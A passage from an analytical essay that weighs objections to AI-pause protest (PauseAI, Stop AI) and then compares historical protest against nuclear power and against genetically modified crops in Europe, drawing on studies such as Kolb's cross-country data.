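Some sceptics accept that protest can influence politicians but worry that it will lead to bad policy. A legislator who feels pressure without understanding the risk may look for the quickest way to relieve the pressure. Suppose 5,000 constituents write to a senator demanding action on AI, and the senator responds with a bill that puts warning labels on chatbots and bans a few data centres. The constituents might be satisfied, but the companies would train the next model somewhere else. A bad bill could also block useful, harmless AI. And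 if protesters exaggerate, a company's lobbyist can correct them in front of the senator, who may then trust only the lobbyist on the science.

These sceptics would rather have activists point politicians towards scientists who can explain the danger. Da Rui and Fournes answer that protest and expert advice work together, because experts can explain what a law should contain and voters can make it politically safe to pass. This is persuasive as long as experts reach senators before the bill is written. PauseAI's choice of one simple demand also helps, because a senator can't easily mistake a weaker measure, such as a warning label, for a pause. The group doesn't always lead with extinction, though. One of its 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about larger risks, and some of the people it attracts will presumably never become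 concerned about those risks.

### Keeping both parties

AI safety still has support in both main American parties. In 2025, for example, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal jointly proposed a law to test the most advanced systems. Many inside advocates fear that protest would end this bipartisan support by making AI safety look like a left-wing cause, as happened with climate change. Supporting it would then hurt conservative politicians politically.

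Polarisation could hurt PauseAI more than most groups, because it wants a treaty. Two-thirds of the US Senate must consent to a treaty, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Presidents can make some international agreements without the Senate, but their successors can drop them just as easily. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that the movement must avoid polarisation "at all costs". PauseAI US therefore welcomes anyone who accepts its proposals, whatever their politics, and tries to word its messages for both parties.

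Staying quiet would not have kept AI out of party politics, however. The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order, which inside advocates had helped to bring about with almost no public protest. Once the industry funds candidates, the parties will probably take positions whatever activists do. A movement with visible conservative members might even slow that process. The concern about partisanship is stronger for protests that resemble those of other left-wing causes, such as a march led by Extinction Rebellion.

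### The people inside the companies

Critics of protest fear that crowds outside AI companies' offices will make safety-minded staff defensive. These staff can help bring about a pause in ways protesters cannot, because they know what the systems can do, their warnings are hard to dismiss as ignorant, and they can resign in public. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed slowing the race (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*).

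The same fear has split the lawful wing of the movement. In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership over attacks on people's character. Elmore has written that it is wrong to work for AI companies at all, and has called for AI developers to face "Nuremberg trials". One commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* argues that a safety researcher at a company might publish evidence of danger that PauseAI could take to politicians, but would have little reason to help people who planned to put the researcher on trial.

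PauseAI said it condemns harmful actions, not the people responsible, and it treated attacks on character as a breach of nonviolence. Several commenters found this absurd. They argued that judging people's character is a normal part of holding them to account, and that a criminal trial is the civilised alternative to violence. Elmore's defence, as another commenter summarises it, is that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind.

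None of this is an argument against marching itself. The 1,200 workers signed their statement less than three weeks after hundreds of people marched past some of their offices. The march probably didn't cause the statement, but it evidently didn't put the workers off either. Personal abuse is a different matter, but a movement can march without it.

### The view that AI should not be slowed

All of these objections come from people who want AI development to be safer or slower. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes slowing it, writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. On this view, a protest that succeeds in slowing AI does more harm than one that fails. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) is just as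 unsympathetic to the protesters, and puts the word "protests" in quotation marks.

Andreessen is right that delay does harm. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one in ten of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths. But extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a one-year pause would, in expectation, prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. PauseAI's demand also covers only advanced general-purpose systems, so companies could still develop many specialised medical tools.

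Andreessen would reject the calculation, because he has called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error". If he is right, a pause has drawbacks and almost no benefits. Others accept the danger but think a pause would increase it by letting China take the lead. PauseAI asks for a treaty that binds every country, and never for one country to stop alone. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the demand much harder to achieve.

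### What the disagreement turns on

People who block doors, people who only march and people who would rather do neither disagree partly about values, and evidence can't settle all of that. But they also make conflicting predictions, and five questions of fact matter most:

- Does protest change policy on technology? Stop AI and PauseAI both need it to. Inside advocates can accept that protests came before some famous bans and still give the credit to accidents, rising costs or expert advice.
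- Is AI too different from earlier technologies for their history to be a guide? The money at stake and the rivalry between countries might defeat tactics that worked elsewhere.
- Does disruption repel the public? If it does, PauseAI is right to keep its distance from blockades. If it mostly draws attention to the cause, strict legality may be costing the movement support.
- Do courts help? Stop AI hoped for an acquittal. Volunteer lawyers connected with PauseAI are exploring lawsuits against governments for negligence over AI risk, which would not require anyone to get arrested.
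- Can a movement that recruits online stay nonviolent? Elmore relies on vetting volunteers and keeping tight control of the message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence.

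## Nuclear power: when protest stopped plants and when it did not

Nuclear power is a good test of whether protest can change policy on a technology, because people in many countries protested against it in similar ways and got very different results. In the 1960s, almost every political party in the rich democracies supported nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, governments planned many more reactors, and local residents, environmentalists and students tried to stop them with marches, lawsuits and occupations of building sites. By 1986, Denmark had given up on nuclear power without building a nuclear plant, while France had built dozens of reactors.

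### Four sites

The occupation at Wyhl, a village in south-west Germany, inspired many others. Felix Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, describes how a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor in early 1975. Police removed them, but several thousand came back within days, and protesters held the site for most of the year. In March a court in Freiburg withdrew the order that had let the builders start work while opponents challenged the permit. The judges doubted that a delay would cause a power shortage. The occupation ended when the state government, the contractor and the protesters informally agreed to a halt. A higher court upheld the permit in 1982, but the state's premier announced the next year that the region did not yet need the electricity, and the plant was never built. The occupation and the lawsuits had delayed the plant for several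 years, during which the case for it weakened.

The protest at Wyhl inspired opponents of a two-reactor plant at Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) reports that about 2,000 people demonstrated there in 1977, organised by the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of New England groups that trained its members in nonviolence. Police arrested 1,414 of them. Construction went on, and the owners finished one reactor in 1986 and cancelled the other. The finished reactor stood idle until 1990, partly because the governor of Massachusetts, Michael Dukakis, refused to help plan the evacuation of nearby towns in his state. By then the main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, had gone bankrupt after spending billions on a plant that earned nothing. Licensing disputes, rising costs and a hostile governor set the company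 back years, but the mass arrests caused very little delay.

Austria had finished its first reactor, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, by 1978. The governing Social Democrats put it to a referendum that they expected to win, but 50.47% voted against the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and it never ran. Most leaders of the conservative opposition had argued for a No, although their party officially took neither side. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had also hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote against a reactor that many of them liked. Protest had made the plant controversial enough to need a referendum, but party rivalry probably decided the outcome, which Kolb calls "sort of an accident".

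At Plogoff, in western Brittany, residents fought a planned nuclear plant for years. François Mitterrand's new government cancelled it in June 1981 but cut the rest of the French programme only slightly, and Kolb attributes that cut to an expected surplus of electricity. In 2017 France still got 72% of its electricity from nuclear power. Protesters achieved their local goal of stopping the plant but made almost no progress towards ending nuclear power in France.

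A company can also give up one site to secure another. Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility, dropped its plan for a plant at Bodega Bay in 1964 after a six-year fight. It then promised the Sierra Club, its main opponent, that it would not build on the scenic Nipomo Dunes if the club supported a plant at Diablo Canyon. The deal split the opposition, and both Diablo Canyon reactors were running by 1986.

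### Counting the reactors that countries gave up

Famous sites are a poor sample. Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunities* that researchers prefer to study strong or successful movements, which makes it almost impossible to tell whether a movement's strength matters. He therefore compared 18 rich democracies, including several where hardly anyone protested. His comparison ends at the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 so that the accident's effects would not distort the results.

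His measure is the number of prevented reactors divided by the number originally planned. The Netherlands, for example, had two reactors running and dropped plans for three more, so it scores 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Scores range from 0% for a country that built everything it had planned to 100% for one that gave up its whole programme. This is a better measure than how much nuclear electricity a country produces. Switzerland got a far larger share of its electricity from reactors than Canada did, but it abandoned 44% of its programme while Canada abandoned none.

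However, the measure counts small and large reactors equally. The two Dutch reactors had a combined capacity of only 517 megawatts, so if the three cancelled ones were planned at 1,000 megawatts each, the Netherlands gave up about 85% of its planned capacity. A more serious problem is that the measure can include reactors that utilities cancelled for reasons other than protest. The United States scores 40%, but Piazza and Perretti, counting over a longer period, find that utilities cancelled only 46% of planned American reactors (108 of 237) for any reason. Kolb therefore can't have excluded many cancellations with purely economic causes. He did make such an allowance for France, which scores 0 despite Plogoff.

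The table gives his scores. Movement strength (0 to 8) combines local resistance with mass protest. *Elite division* (0 to 3) means open disagreement over an issue among politicians, officials, business leaders and the press, but he measures it only by the positions of political parties. Public opposition is the percentage of people against nuclear power minus the percentage in favour. *Institutional openness* (0 to 12) means how many points of access, such as courts, federal states and referendums, a political system gives challengers.

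| Country | Programme prevented (%) | Movement strength | Elite division | Public opposition (points) | Institutional openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 100 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Denmark | 100 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Ireland | 100 | 5 | 3 | 24 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 100 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Norway | 100 | 5 | 2 | 72 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 60 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 44 | 7 | 2 | −1 | 10 |
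| United States | 40 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Spain | 39 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| West Germany | 34 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| Italy | 25 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 7 |
| Finland | 20 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Sweden | 8 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| Belgium | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 8 | 0 | −14 | 1 |
| Japan | 0 | 3 | 1 | −27 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 2 | 1 | −13 | 0 |

### Which factors went with success

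To compare the factors, Kolb uses Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Countries with more divided elites prevented more of their nuclear programmes (0.63), and so did countries with more hostile publics (0.57). Movement strength had a weaker correlation (0.34), which fell just short of statistical significance. For example, French protesters were as strong as any but failed, facing united parties and a public that liked nuclear power, while the much weaker Dutch movement stopped most of what it opposed.

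Movement strength may still matter. With only 18 countries, a test will often miss a moderate effect, and France alone lowers the correlation considerably. The two countries with the weakest movements, Belgium and Canada, also prevented nothing. Kolb thinks a movement needs some minimum strength to achieve anything.

The correlation for institutional openness is 0.11 across all 18 countries, but 0.51 when he removes Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no reactors when their movements began. He argues that a government that has not started building can drop the idea cheaply. One that has already spent billions is unlikely to change its policy, so opponents have to obstruct plants one by one through courts, state governments or referendums. Successful movements therefore tended to have either open institutions or both divided elites and a public hostile to nuclear power.

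The causes are hard to separate because they occur together. The four countries without reactors were also small, with divided parties and publics hostile to nuclear power. Any of these conditions could have made their governments give way. The sample leaves out eight democracies for which Kolb could not find good studies in English.

Elite division is the most consistent factor, but it needs the most careful interpretation. A country gets the top score for division when a major party opposes new reactors, so if that party then wins an election and cancels them, as happened in Spain, the supposed cause is almost the same thing as the result. Protest may also have caused the division, or politicians' doubts may have encouraged protest. Division wasn't enough to stop construction in Sweden, where the parties fought bitterly over nuclear power but the country still built nearly all its planned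 reactors.

### How protest could have stopped reactors

Correlations cannot show how a protest stopped a reactor, so Kolb also follows several countries over time to see whether protests worked through disruption, the courts or public opinion.

Kolb's clearest example of the public-opinion route is Denmark. An anti-nuclear group persuaded parliament to postpone its decision and pay for a public information campaign. In August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls that opposition was strong, and declared that Denmark would introduce nuclear power only with broad public support. In Ireland, about 15,000 people came to a festival near the proposed plant at Carnsore Point in 1978. The main opposition party dropped its commitment to nuclear power in May 1980, and the energy minister postponed the plant the same month. The evidence for Ireland is thinner because Kolb had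 no poll from 1980 and estimated voters' views by drawing a straight line between the polls of 1978 and 1982.

Spain's Socialists won the 1982 election, declared a moratorium and halted five reactors under construction. Two of them were at Lemóniz in the Basque Country, where the armed separatist group ETA had murdered two senior engineers, so the government was under pressure from violence as well as public opinion.

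These cases show politicians responding to voters, but they provide much less evidence about whether protest changed voters' minds. Kolb concedes that hardly anyone had studied the question. The sociologist Allan Mazur found that American newspapers and broadcasters covered nuclear power more in years with bigger demonstrations, but more coverage does not necessarily turn people against a technology.

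Kolb compares court challenges to nuclear plants in West Germany and France. A German law of 1976 allowed a plant only if its builders had taken every precaution that science and technology made possible. The law did not define those precautions, so judges had to decide how much safety was enough. In 1977 they suspended construction at four plants. French law let opponents challenge little except procedure, and they lost almost every time when they sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981.

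Even in West Germany, the courts permanently stopped only one plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, which had already run for a short time. Lawsuits hindered nuclear power more by delaying plants. Officials spent longer on each permit to make it "court-proof", and safety rules became stricter. According to a 1981 study that Kolb cites, German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without the delays and rule changes. The delays also gave utilities time to discover that they had overestimated demand for electricity.

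Most of the evidence for the disruption route comes from Brokdorf, in northern Germany. In late 1976 the builders moved in equipment overnight, and two weeks later about 10,000 people came to the site. Some broke through police barriers and fought officers. Nuclear power became a leading national issue, and regional branches of both governing parties turned against it. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982, which amounted to a *de facto moratorium* (a halt in approvals or building that no law declares).

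French protesters tried much the same thing in July 1977, when between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the reactor site at Malville. The march ended in a violent battle with police from which the movement never fully recovered. Kolb thinks party politics explains the difference between the two countries. West Germany's new Green Party could make the governing parties lose a state election by taking a few percent of the vote, while French anti-nuclear candidates posed no electoral threat to any party.

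This is plausible, but some of the dates don't fit. Parliament passed the law on safety precautions in August 1976, before the fighting at Brokdorf, and by Kolb's own account the earlier occupation at Wyhl had not caused a national crisis. The fighting also makes Brokdorf a poor precedent for nonviolent direct action, because nobody can say what a peaceful crowd of 10,000 would have achieved.

### Institutions and allies

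Herbert Kitschelt had already argued in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) that institutions determine what protest can achieve. He compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany on how easily outsiders could influence a policy while the government was making it, and how well the government could then carry it out. The French state was hard to influence and good at carrying out its plans, so protesters achieved little. The Swedish government listened to its critics early and adjusted its policy. In the United States and West Germany, opponents could obstruct plants that the authorities had already approved, which led to delay and stalemate.

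Kitschelt and Kolb classify the same countries in opposite ways, although they appear to agree about openness. Kitschelt treats Sweden as open and West Germany as fairly closed, whereas Sweden scores 2 on Kolb's openness index and West Germany scores 8. The index counts strong courts and federal systems as openness, while Kitschelt treats them mainly as obstacles to carrying out a policy. Together, their studies support the narrower claim that courts and federal systems help people who want to block construction.

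Kitschelt also considers another explanation, that governments protect nuclear power most firmly where they have no strong oil companies to rely on. This fits France and the United States but not West Germany and Sweden, which retreated from nuclear power despite having weak energy industries.

Marco Giugni is more pessimistic in *Useless Protest?*. He tested whether American policy followed the rise and fall of anti-nuclear, environmental and peace protest between 1977 and 1995, and found that protest had little effect, if any. Any effect depended on having political allies and favourable public opinion at the same time. In *Social Protest and Policy Change*, he extends the comparison to Italy and Switzerland, and adds that governments concede more readily on some issues than on others.

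Kolb objects that Giugni's book measures success by how much nuclear power a country produces, which leaves out reactors that were never built. The measure also detects effects late. If a protest in 1977 led a utility to drop a reactor due to open in 1988, production figures would not reflect it until 1988. Giugni's results are therefore better evidence against quick effects than against slow ones. Giugni and Kolb still agree that protest rarely works without help from politicians or voters.

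### Costs, demand and accidents

Many people think that economics would have stopped the reactors even without the protests, and in the United States the timing supports this view. Utilities' orders for reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the arrests at Seabrook, as inflation raised construction costs and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century.

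Kolb replies that costs rose partly because of protest, through lawsuits, delays and stricter rules. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) offers some support, finding that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If those states had been expensive places to build in general, coal plants should have cost more there too. The study can't separate the effect of protest from that of stricter regulators elected by the same voters, and neither protest nor regulation explains why demand slowed. Protest probably made a bad investment worse, and did the most harm to projects that were already in trouble.

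Accidents are the other rival explanation. The preliminary paper *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) examined the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. After Chernobyl, the average democracy added between 0.7 and 1.2 fewer reactors a year than before. The fall was much smaller in other countries, and one version of the analysis found no fall there.

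The fall in reactor openings began almost immediately after Chernobyl, which is a problem for the argument that the accident caused it. Reactors take years to build, so most of those that opened in the late 1980s were ordered in the 1970s. Some of the drop must therefore reflect a lack of orders long before the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as one factor among several.

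Protesters made use of Chernobyl, and Makarin and colleagues conclude that fossil-fuel interests also took advantage of the public fear that followed. After the accident, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against it much more. Crediting protest with everything that happened after 1986 would overlook the role of these interests.

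Chernobyl was a trigger event for all of Europe, but reactions differed widely between countries. On the German side of a bridge over the Rhine, officials told children not to play on the grass, while officials on the French side declared lettuce safe to eat. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted protests in four countries and found that they surged in West Germany, rose slightly in France and Switzerland, and did not change in the Netherlands. West German protesters already had the support of a major party and were fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident.

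This supports the view that a movement must exist before an accident to benefit from it. But Dutch policy changed without a surge of protest. The government faced an election within weeks and quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters with little to protest about. Fear could also affect elections directly. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) found that Swedes in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Greens. In Italy, almost 80% of voters backed the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum (*The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs*, 2017), and the country went on to close all its reactors.

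### What winning and losing did to the movement

Cancelling a reactor could also lead to more protest. Piazza and Perretti studied American counties within 100 miles of a proposed reactor, using 341 anti-nuclear protests that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1995. Each cancelled reactor was associated with 27% more anti-nuclear protest nearby, and each completed reactor with 14% less. After a reactor was completed, protests about other causes rose by about 2%, which suggests that some activists moved on to those causes.

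In 1974 a farmer named Sam Lovejoy sabotaged a weather tower at the site of a planned plant in Montague, Massachusetts, then turned himself in and gave the police a written statement of his reasons. The utility postponed the plant the next year and later abandoned it. Lovejoy and others later founded the Clamshell Alliance. After the Seabrook protests, people also began protesting at two older plants nearby that had caused no controversy before.

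The study compares each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between places can't explain the result. But a local movement that was already growing could have caused both the cancellation and the later protests.

Activists sometimes misjudged whether they were winning. Bill Moyer, a Seabrook protester whose scheme of activist roles PauseAI has borrowed, recalled that by 1978 many activists thought the movement was dying because new reactors kept opening. But utilities had ordered those reactors years earlier, and by then had almost stopped ordering more.

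### The cost of the reactors nobody built

Stopping a reactor was a success for the movement, but it could still be a mistake, depending largely on what the country used instead. Norway had plenty of hydropower and lost little. Ireland built a large coal station at Moneypoint, and Austria built one near Zwentendorf. Some leading environmentalists of the 1970s openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary fuel. A coal plant that replaces one large reactor emits roughly seven million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and its smoke kills people even in normal operation.

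Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl has led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution, including 141 million in the United States. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, this assumes that 389 more reactors would otherwise exist, each saving more than 800,000 years of life. Makarin and colleagues warn that the total "should not be interpreted literally", and they leave out the benefit of having fewer reactors that could melt down.

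The total is probably far too high. If each death from air pollution takes away about ten years of life, the total implies some 32 million deaths. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that all the nuclear power generated since 1971 had prevented about 1.8 million deaths. The missing reactors would have been about as numerous as the existing ones, so they would be unlikely to have saved nearly twenty times as many lives. But even a million deaths would be terrible. By comparison, international agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation.

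Protesters were only partly responsible for stopping reactors, since costs, accidents and fossil-fuel lobbying stopped many too. Their pressure also led to stricter safety standards, and Danish opponents of nuclear power helped start the wind industry that now supplies about half of Denmark's electricity. But Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running longer because they had built so few new ones, and that older reactors have more accidents. They also cite a study estimating that Germany's reactor closures after the 2011 Fukushima accident cost society three to eight billion euros a year.

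World nuclear capacity kept growing after Chernobyl, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026), and several governments have since changed their minds. Sweden has dropped its plan to phase out nuclear power, and both Sweden and the Netherlands want new reactors. California decided in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, and Italy's government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back. Germany, however, closed its last reactors in 2023. The most lasting victories were in the five countries that had never run a nuclear power station and still have not, although Denmark's government began studying the idea in 2025.

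## Genetically modified crops and biotechnology: Europe's moratorium and its limits

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. In April 1996 the European Union approved imports of a soybean that Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Three years later several governments blocked all new GM crop approvals, and the EU granted none until May 2004. This was a de facto moratorium, like the gap in West German reactor licences after Brokdorf.

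Monsanto had not expected this. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* quotes a British spokeswoman for the company telling campaigners that "people will have Roundup Ready soya, whether they like it or not".

### From approval to moratorium

The first trigger event came in March 1996 and did not involve genetic modification. After years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech* (Levidow, 2009) cites a European Parliament report that accused the European Commission, the EU's executive, of covering up the problem to protect the beef market.

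That autumn, American ships brought the first GM soya to European ports. It was unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya, which goes into a large share of processed food, so shoppers had no way to avoid it. A French newspaper ran the headline "Alerte au soja fou" (mad soya alert). Greenpeace activists in rubber dinghies won publicity by delaying ships at several ports, but they did not keep the soya out.

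In January 1997 the Commission approved Bt 176, a maize that makes its own insecticide, for import and planting. France had sponsored the application and was the only member state in favour. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks. Then the French government refused to let its own farmers grow it. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, notes that Greenpeace's French campaign had won only moderate press coverage until then, and that the government's contradictory decision did more to draw public attention.

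In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. She had nothing to do with food, but she was the first encounter with biotechnology for many Greeks and Italians. Within a day, newspapers went from celebrating the achievement to using phrases like "Hitler's dream".

Britain turned against GM food in February 1999. Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist, had said on television the previous summer that GM potatoes harmed rats, and had lost his post. When other scientists publicly supported him, GM food led the national news for more than a week. (The Royal Society later judged his experiments too flawed to support any conclusion.) The major supermarkets promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, as Iceland, a frozen-food chain, had done a year earlier. In March, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer formed an alliance with Carrefour and other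 continental chains to find GM-free supplies.

In June 1999 France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national ministers vote, and 26 were enough to prevent a majority. The Commission could still legally approve a crop itself when ministers could not agree, as it had done with Bt 176. But its members had all resigned in March 1999 over a fraud scandal and were serving as caretakers. Austria had also already shown that a country could ban what the Commission approved. Tiberghien and Papic argue that deciding by default exposed how little legitimacy the procedure had, which gave campaigners and small states an opening.

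### Public opinion before and after

Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, sorted people by whether they thought GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Opponents, who gave the unfavourable answer to all four questions, rose from 20% of everyone interviewed in 1996 to 24% in 1999, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. More of the lost support seems to have turned into uncertainty than into firm opposition. Among the "decided public", opponents rose from 39% to 53%, but this group leaves out everyone whose answers were incomplete or fitted no common pattern, which was more than half the sample in 1999.

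In the table, support is the percentage of people with an opinion who thought GM food should be encouraged, according to EU surveys. The figures for opponents come from Gaskell and are percentages of the decided public. The last column gives each government's position in June 1999, when seven others signed a milder statement promising caution.

| Country | Support 1996 (%) | Support 1999 (%) | Opponents 1999 (%) | Position in June 1999 |
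|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 81 | Block |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 70 | Milder statement |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 29 | 70 | Block |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 65 | Block |
| France | 43 | 28 | 65 | Block |
| Sweden | 35 | 33 | 59 | Milder statement |
| Belgium | 57 | 40 | 53 | Milder statement |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 53 | Neither |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 51 | Milder statement |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 51 | Block |
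| Portugal | 63 | 47 | 45 | Neither |
| Ireland | 57 | 45 | 44 | Neither |
| Finland | 65 | 57 | 31 | Milder statement |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 30 | Milder statement |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 25 | Milder statement |

Four of the five blocking governments had some of the most hostile publics in Europe. The change in public support since 1996 was a much worse predictor of which governments joined the block. Denmark joined although support there had not changed, while Belgium and Portugal stayed out although support had fallen by 17 and 16 points.

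The second survey also came too late to show what had prompted the governments to act. *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Allum, Bauer and colleagues, dates it to November 1999, five months after the June declaration and nine months after the British supermarkets acted. Those decisions may themselves have alarmed people. In Gaskell's British focus groups, people took the supermarkets' withdrawal as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

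### Which link did the work

Uprooting trial plots probably did not produce the moratorium. *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (Doherty and Hayes, 2011) finds that activists pulled up crops on a large scale in only two EU countries, Britain and France. In Britain, they had damaged 40 small trial sites by the end of 1998 and damaged another 70 in 1999, yet the government stayed out of the blocking group. Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg joined the group, though none of them had a comparable campaign. In France, crop-pulling was still sporadic in June 1999.

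The presence of Green ministers is a slightly better explanation. France and Italy both had Green environment ministers in 1999, but so did Germany, which signed only the milder statement, and Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg had no Greens in government.

Seifert gives most of the credit to national governments. They could ban approved crops at home, delay new approvals in Brussels and rewrite the Commission's proposals, and he thinks they did so mainly because their voters were angry. The governments' reasons differed. According to Levidow, Danish officials worried about weedkiller in groundwater, Austria was promoting organic farming, and Italian politicians wanted to protect local specialities. A campaign against GM crops could therefore succeed in several countries without persuading every government of the same thing.

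Government action can explain why approvals stopped, but not fully why GM food disappeared from the shops. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman points to the structure of the food industry. European supermarkets sold many products under their own names, so a customer who distrusted an ingredient would blame the shop. GM soya tasted no better than ordinary soya and shoppers saw no saving from it, so a supermarket could drop it to please worried customers without annoying many others. Once one chain had done so, its rivals had a reason to follow. Greenpeace and other groups added to the pressure by testing products and publishing blacklists. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro also credit a small number of activists with changing how people saw GM food and closing markets to it.

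Events after the moratorium support this explanation. The Commission ended it in May 2004 by approving a GM sweetcorn, and if governments had been the only obstacle, GM food should have returned to the shelves. Levidow found that retailers were still boycotting GM food about a decade after their boycott began. Governments did help to sustain the boycott, because from April 2004 EU law required a label on food with GM ingredients, and no supermarket wanted to be the one selling food with that label.

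Campaigners got much of what they wanted from private companies such as supermarkets, which could act within days and without a vote. None of Kolb's five mechanisms quite covers the supermarkets' role.

The campaigners also depended heavily on luck and timing. BSE, the soya shipments and Dolly affected many countries at once, and Greenpeace had offices in most of them. Campaigners achieved little with the same arguments where the public was less receptive, as in Spain. Spanish farmers have grown GM maize commercially since 1998.

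### Crop-pulling in Britain

Most British crop-pullers worked at night, in small groups of people who had earlier protested against road building. They tried to seem harmless. In Fife, for example, activists left giant X shapes in the fields they had destroyed and issued a press release written as if by aliens.

A smaller campaign, genetiX snowball, wanted people to pull up plants openly and go to court for it. More than 1,000 people pledged to take part, but very few did, and those who did were hampered by injunctions from Monsanto and others. Some activists who worked at night opposed the campaign because they thought accepting arrest meant accepting the state's authority.

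Activists claimed to have damaged 91 of the 476 sites in a British government programme of farm-scale trials that ended in 2003. The trials still produced results, and in March 2004 the government was ready to let Bayer sell a GM maize. Bayer had faced more than 50 protests in the preceding months, but when it withdrew the maize, it said the government's conditions had made the crop uneconomic. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially.

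### The volunteer reapers and the French ban

In France the campaign became much larger and more open. José Bové, a sheep farmer and a leader of the small farmers' union Confédération paysanne, had been destroying GM crops since the late 1990s. In 2003 he and others launched the Faucheurs volontaires ("volunteer reapers"), and about 7,000 people registered. Members signed a charter of nonviolence, showed their faces and used only their hands and feet to destroy crops.

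One reaper told Doherty and Hayes that 58 people pulled up a Monsanto maize trial at Poinville in August 2007. About ten police officers were waiting, too few to stop them. The activists handed over a list of their names, showed their identity cards and asked permission to carry the maize to a nearby Monsanto factory. The police asked them to remove the pollen first, and the reaper thought one or two officers had helped.

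The reapers destroyed about half of France's field trials every summer from 2004 to 2007. The French seed company Limagrain moved its trials out of Europe, and no new ones began in France after 2007. Courts gave the activists fines and suspended sentences, and Bové spent 42 days in prison in 2003 for destroying experimental rice. In its direct effect on a technology, this is one of the most successful campaigns of open law-breaking on record. It worked through disruption, by making outdoor research in France pointless regardless of public opinion.

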